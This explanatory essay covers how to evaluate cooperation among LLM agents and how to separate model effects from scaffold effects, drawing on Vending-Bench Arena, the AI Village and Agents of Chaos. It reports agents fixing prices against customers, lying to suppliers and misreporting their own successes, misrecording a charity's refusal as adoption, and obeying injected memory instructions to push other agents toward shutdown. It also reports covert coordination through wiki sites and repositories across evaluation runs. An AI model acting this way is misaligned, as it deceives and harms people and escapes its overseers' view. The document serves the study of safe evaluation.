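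On the sepsis task, the effect of switching from a plain team to a single agent also depended on the model. The switch raised the score by 59.5 points for Mythos Preview but by 0.9 points for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Mythos Preview, so this interaction between model and setup varies by task.

Another experiment by Anthropic shows that testing agents individually can miss differences between models that appear when agents have to share information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. But a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran.

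Changing how agents communicate doesn't always change the outcome. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny. In both cases, the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense.

Separating the contributions of model and scaffold more generally requires data on many models in many scaffolds. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) assembles 27,803 records of agents at work, from 80 models and 50 scaffolds. The collection allows comparisons of the same model in different scaffolds and of different models on the same task. But it excludes runs with multiple agents, so it can't show whether the same patterns hold for cooperation. It also excludes scaffolds that the researchers couldn't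 identify, including customized ones, which many companies probably use.

### The AI Village

Agents also coordinate in ways that nobody planned. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used wiki sites as improvised message boards. Observing agents over long periods can reveal behavior that researchers would not think to test for. The best-documented example is the AI Village, where agents from several companies have pursued shared and individual goals since April 2025. The agents have their own computers, a group chat and internet access.

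In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes a scaffold with many features that stabilize the agents' behavior. About every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember, then starts a new session that includes those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. The prompt also repeats the current goal, and agents need human approval before they contact strangers. The operators added the approval rule because agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be. With the rule in place, a count of unwanted emails would partly measure the operators' decisions.

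Memory affected how the agents treated people and each other. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a project in which agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International politely declined. The agents reinterpreted the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful and saved this to memory to mention in future messages. They eventually told other people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

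In another case, the agents played a game in which any of them might secretly be a saboteur. They voted one out after it had a technical failure. A human administrator later confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in memory that the excluded agent had falsely claimed to have technical problems. An agent reading that note weeks later would have a reason not to cooperate and no access to the correction.

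The models and the memory system both contributed to these errors. The models wrote the entries, and a more careful model might have recorded the rejection accurately. The scaffold then preserved the mistake and gave it to the agent again in later sessions.

Agents can build parts of their own scaffold. During a day spent improving their memory, Opus 4.7 noticed that it had sent duplicate messages despite a saved rule against doing so. GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to block duplicates, according to another model's summary in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). If duplicates become rarer after that, the improvement would be due partly to the script and partly to the model that wrote it.

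One comparison in the Village comes closer to an experiment. The Village's operators ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This suggests that the usual scaffold wasn't limiting that model much. But they compared only one model and judged its abilities informally, and two equally competent agents could still treat others differently.

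Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. The Village held a second charity fundraiser a year after the first, with newer models, and raised less money. By then its operators had closed the group chat to human visitors, who used to help the agents, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty, as AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) points out. So the result can't show whether the newer models were better or worse at raising money together.

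### *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make a small group of agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold with lasting memory files, scheduled tasks and access to email and chat. They could run commands without restrictions and edit their own instructions.

These tools shaped how the agents dealt with each other. When a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to keep answering each other's messages, they did so for about an hour and designed a protocol for working together. In an earlier conversation, Flux mistook its own messages in the chat for messages from a second copy of itself.

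Memory also gave outsiders a way to influence the group. One researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a set of rules that the researcher could still edit, then added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time, but at other times it tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

Someone who didn't own either agent asked Doug and Mira, both running Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, so the model alone did not determine the response. Doug then warned Mira that the request might be a manipulation attempt, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new rule in Mira's memory files, so Mira might not have kept the promise once it could no longer see the conversation.

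The study can't separate the model's effects from those of its surroundings. One owner's four agents all ran Kimi K2.5, and another owner's two agents both ran Claude, so a difference between the two groups could come from the models, from how the owners had set up the agents or from what the visiting researchers tried on them. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often agents fail, but their cases do prove that these failures can happen.

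Observations like these can still provide material for experiments. The Village has released more than a year of transcripts, so researchers could replay the moment before an agent decided whether to trust the one that had been voted out. They could run it many times with the false accusation removed from memory or with a different model. The replays would be most reliable for the next decision or two, because after that the other agents would have to respond to events that never happened in the original run.

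## Which safety claims each measurement supports

People usually measure cooperation to support a claim about safety, for example that a training method worked or that a product is ready to launch. The table lists four of these claims. Each needs its own test, and a test that is enough to establish one may be nearly useless for another.

| Claim | What to test | What would make the result outdated |
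|---|---|---|
| "Training made this model more cooperative" | The model before and after training, in the same scaffold | Using the model in a very different scaffold |
| "This product's agents will cooperate for a month" | The full agent system, over a month's work | Any change of model or scaffold |
| "These weights are safe to release" | The model in many scaffolds, including almost none, with the worst result reported | Fine-tuning, or a new kind of scaffold |
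| "Agents from different firms will get along" | Mixed populations of those firms' agents | A change in the mix |

### "Training made this model more cooperative"

Suppose a company updates its purchasing agent with a newly trained model and a new daily reminder about the budget, and the agent's cooperation rate in a shared-budget test rises from 60% to 85%. To learn what the training did, the company also has to run the old model with the new reminder. If that combination scores 84%, the training added only 1 point. Customers still get the full 25-point improvement, but the company shouldn't expect the same improvement from the new model in a product without the reminder.

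Developers don't always hold everything else fixed when they compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, gives scores on OfficeQA, a test of reasoning over Treasury documents, of 78.1% for Opus 5 and 77.6% for Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 ran with its production safety classifiers, which pass refused requests to Opus 4.8, while Opus 4.8 ran without them. Anthropic discloses this difference, so readers can see that the half-point lead may not come from the model alone.

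### Vending-Bench Arena

A test with an elaborate scaffold can still support a claim about training. One example is Vending-Bench Arena, run by the testing company Andon Labs.

It grew out of a single-agent test, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent finds suppliers by email, haggles, restocks and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives each model's score as an average over five runs. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to TechFeed.

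In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

Customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, so the sellers face a social dilemma. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of GPT-5.6 Sol in this situation. All the agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14. If three sellers split the customers evenly at $2.15, each earns 65 cents on a third of the sales. A seller at $2.14 earns 64 cents on nearly all of them, for almost three times the profit.

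Breaking a cartel also helps customers, though only by a cent in this case. A tester could count how often agents keep their agreements with each other, or how often they avoid agreements that hurt customers. Breaking a cartel can lower the first rate and raise the second.

The two tests are also easy to confuse. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a business alone, but in the Arena it came second with about $7,000, behind Sol's $7,400. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly reports the $11,182 as the highest final balance in the competition.

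Earlier Claude models had behaved badly in both tests. Opus 4.6 organized a cartel with all three of its competitors, according to the website Claude World. It also won a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought only from them. It counted the refunds it had avoided paying among its successes. Andon Labs reported similar conduct by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes some of this misconduct to training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed the training for Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs then found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct when the new model ran Vending-Bench 2.

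Vending-Bench supplies its own tools and memory management, so neither model was close to bare. But both had the same scaffold, so the scaffold alone can't explain the difference. Opus 4.8 also lost the skills that the removed training should have taught. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. We'd expect Opus 4.8 to lose both the dishonesty and the business skills if one kind of training had encouraged both.

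The attribution is far from proven. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 probably differ in other ways, and Anthropic gives no scores for two models that differ only in whether they had the business training. Anthropic also mentions only Opus 4.7 in its explanation, although Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had behaved similarly.

Some misconduct remained. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. The next model, Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a competing offer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap this large would appear in about one comparison in ten, so it is at most weak evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to it. Fable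 5 also dealt with other agents much more, which may have given it more chances to collude.

Even the same scaffold can affect two models differently. Anthropic ran both models at two effort levels, which influence how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Raising the effort setting from High to Max increased Opus 4.7's balance by $2,966 and lowered Opus 4.8's by $2,795. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context filled up faster and the scaffold compacted it more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did worse because it lost more of its memory this way. If so, part of the $7,945 gap between the models at Max comes from memory loss, and the $2,184 gap at High is a better estimate of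 the effect of changing the model.

A more convincing test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in the business training, running each in the Arena many times at the same effort level. The testers would count lies and cartels, and also compactions, in case one copy lost more of its memory than the other.

Even that would mainly show how the models behave in this simulation. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, the reason seemed to be the risk of getting caught. In one case it reasoned that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Agents in the Arena can report each other for unfair behavior, so removing the reporting tool might produce more cartels without any change in training. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Vending-Bench is obviously a test. A model might lie there because it treats the business as a game, or stay honest because it suspects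 that someone is grading its honesty.

### What system cards test

System cards before the one for Opus 5 also included basic multi-agent capability tests. Anthropic reported a multi-agent score of 86.57% for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts online, and the Opus 4.8 card has a whole section of multi-agent results. William Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, was therefore not quite right when he wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card.

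But Anderson is right about the larger gap, because these tests measure how well a team performs, not whether its members cooperate when their interests conflict. In the Opus 5 card, several copies of the model work on one task, and Anthropic reports their score, speed and cost. A team of ten reached 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. It worked 5.9 times as fast as a single agent, while a team of five worked 5.6 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little time. A cooperation test would have to determine whether this happened because the agents duplicated each other's searches, because they waited for each other, or because the task could not be divided any further.

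System cards sometimes describe conflicts that arose outside planned tests. A passage from the Mythos 5 card, quoted in the comments on Hacker News' *System Card* thread, describes copies of the model that accidentally ended up in the same work directory and began killing each other's processes. Anthropic had seen this only once, in a scaffold it called slightly broken. A single case shows that this can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it would happen in a working scaffold.

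### "This product's agents will cooperate for a month"

This claim is about what a customer would experience, so the test has to include the product's real memory, reminders and monitor. A bare-model test could lead evaluators to wrongly reject a product whose spending limits would have protected the budget, or wrongly approve one whose summaries leave out promises.

Testing a full system for only one day can also mislead. If cooperation has a 2% chance of breaking down permanently each day, it will survive 98% of one-day tests but only about 55% of 30-day runs (0.98³⁰). This assumes the daily risk is constant. If drift raised the risk in the third week, no number of one-day tests would reveal it.

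Calendar time is also a poor measure of a test's length. Vending-Bench simulates a year in a few thousand messages, and a busy customer-service system could exchange that many in a day. A tester should instead match the number of decisions and context compactions the product would go through in a month, and include events such as the end of a budget period.

Even 30 successful month-long runs leave considerable doubt. A system that fails in 9.5% of such runs has about a 5% chance of passing 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, a company would need 299 successful runs. Few companies will do that for a single version of a product, so most claims of this kind should come with a fairly large margin of error.

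The result no longer applies once the model or the scaffold changes, which can happen without the operator's decision. In Anthropic's apps, requests to Fable 5 that trigger certain safety classifiers go to the most recent Opus model instead, according to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). A new Opus release could therefore change the outcome of some requests for someone who still uses Fable 5.

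An operator doesn't always have to repeat the whole month after an update. If it saved the agents' histories on days 10, 20 and 30, it could resume each one with the new version and compare the next few decisions with the old version's. This should catch an immediate change in behavior, but not a slow drift that starts under the new version.

### "These weights are safe to release"

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model in any scaffold, without the monitor in the company's own product. Suppose the model cooperates in 95%, 94%, 92% and 35% of decisions in four scaffolds. The average is 79%, but the company can't stop anyone from using the fourth scaffold, so it should report the 35%. If it tested only its own monitored product, it might report close to 100%.

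Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable 5 for general use and offers Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a few trusted partners. In their shared system card, Anthropic notes which of the two it used for each test. Results for Fable 5 can support claims about that product, while results for Mythos 5 would be a better guide to the risk if someone stole the weights.

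The worst score tends to be too low because it is the lowest of many noisy scores. If a model's true cooperation rate is 90% in each of 20 scaffolds, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest score will be about 82.5% on average. The tester should run the worst scaffold again and report both results. The worst score may also overestimate how well the model cooperates in the worst scaffold built after release, since that scaffold may be worse than all 20.

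Testing an agent with its supports removed can be dangerous. Anderson recounts that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with reduced refusals in the cybersecurity evaluations that led its agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bare test of a capable agent therefore needs strong isolation from the outside world.

Testing a model in any set of scaffolds can't show how it will behave after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues needed only 1,751 examples to make Mistral-7B cooperate almost every time in one game, and a similar number of selfish examples might well do the opposite. Cooperation is also only one part of safety, so a good score in the worst scaffold could support a decision to release weights but couldn't justify it alone.

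The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for a similar range of tests. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign the Code agree to use scaffolding, tools, prompting and fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do. Their evaluations should match both what people who misuse the model could realistically achieve and the scaffolds and tools that the developers expect ordinary users to have. Under the Code, a significant change in how AI systems integrate the model is a reason to update the model's risk report.

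The Code is less specific about multi-agent settings. It lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict between AI systems among the tendencies that can be sources of serious risk, but it doesn't prescribe a multi-agent test. So a developer could test for collusion in a mixed market over many runs, or only with copies of its own model in a short game. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the Code, but the multi-agent section of its Opus 5 card is about speed, score and cost.

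### "Agents from different firms will get along"

Testing each firm's agent only with copies of itself is a mistake. Such a test would have missed how GPT-5.2 exploited a generous partner in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

A mixed test should also measure whether an agent can protect itself. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor in Vending-Bench 2, but much easier for others to cheat. An agent like that might cooperate well in a test with honest partners and still lose its owner's money to a dishonest one.

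The most obvious objection to certifying models in representative mixtures, as Akkil and colleagues propose, is the number of possible mixtures. Ten agents drawn from five models can form 1,001 different populations. If each model can run in three scaffolds, there are 15 kinds of agent and almost 2 million populations. Testing just the 1,001 populations one after another, at 15 days each, would take 41 years.

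But a certifier could make a statistical claim without testing every population. It could draw populations at random, in proportion to how often the agents are likely to meet. If 59 such populations all did well, the certifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them fail overall, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This holds however many possible mixtures there are.

The cost of 59 runs might be manageable. If each agent in a three-agent market used 60 to 100 million tokens, like an agent in Vending-Bench 2, the runs would use about 11 to 18 billion tokens in total, or roughly $11,000 to $18,000 at an assumed average price of $1 per million. A ten-agent town running for 15 days would probably cost more, and somebody would also have to check the logs.

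Random sampling is likely to miss rare populations, however, including dangerous ones. A population that makes up one in 1,000 of those in use has only about a 6% chance of appearing among 59 random draws, and it could be the one in which two firms' agents reliably collude. The certifier should therefore add some populations chosen because they seem likely to fail, such as markets dominated by one model or groups with a single ruthless member. Testing every pair of models would be a quick way to find candidates, since five models form only 15 pairs, including pairs of copies, but some failures would appear only in larger groups.

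Deciding which mixtures of agents are representative is harder. No company knows which agents its own will meet, and the mix changes with every major release. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, so a 15-day run would have taken more than a third of the time between them. Such a certificate should probably list the populations it covers and expire after a few months. It would work better for a marketplace that controls which agents can join than for the open internet.

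### What a study should report

Readers need to know exactly what ran to judge which of these claims a study supports. The table gives an example of this information for an invented two-week study of agents that share a budget.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, effort level and any fallback model |
| Scaffold | Version number, with all prompts and tools published |
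| Stabilizers | Summary at 80% of the context window (31 times per run); daily reminder (14 times); spending limit (blocked 46 withdrawals) |
| Comparisons | Results with all stabilizers, without each one and without any |
| Length | 14 days, 2,100 decisions per agent |
| Runs | 40 started, 30 analyzed, 10 discarded, with the reason for each |

The versions and settings matter because seemingly identical tests can give quite different scores. On Toolathlon, a test of office and research tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 59.3% in Anthropic's version and 52.8% on the public leaderboard. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic explains that its version adds about 3 points and that the leaderboard used the default effort level instead of the maximum. Without that note, a reader might think the two scores came from different models.

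A study should report both whether each stabilizer was switched on and how often it acted. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had the same compaction rule in Vending-Bench, but one of them lost its history more than twice as often. In a cooperation test, a gap like that could be mistaken for a difference in how forgiving the two models are.

Testing every combination of five stabilizers would take 32 conditions. Removing one at a time takes seven, including a condition with all five and one with none, but it can miss stabilizers that back each other up. If a saved note and a daily reminder both state the spending limit, removing only one may change nothing, which would make both look unnecessary. If cooperation collapses in the condition without any stabilizers, the researchers should try removing them in pairs.

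Discarded runs can change the result as much as a stabilizer does. Suppose agents cooperated throughout 27 of the 30 runs in the example, a success rate of 90%. The rate across all 40 runs would be 67.5% if the ten discarded runs were all failures and 92.5% if they were all successes. Runs that stop early because agents got stuck or ran out of money are especially likely to be failures of cooperation, so researchers should check the logs before treating them as technical faults.

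The score also depends on the rule for handling faulty runs. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had used unintended shortcuts on 11 problems in multi-agent BrowseComp. When it reran them with the leaks removed, eight were still correct and the score fell by 0.24 points. Counting all 11 as wrong, as Anthropic did with three similar problems in the single-agent test, would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points. Both rules are defensible, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the better score.

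Finally, a study should report whether agents in different runs could communicate. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that instances of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs. Runs that share information aren't independent observations, so a margin of error calculated as if they were will be too small.
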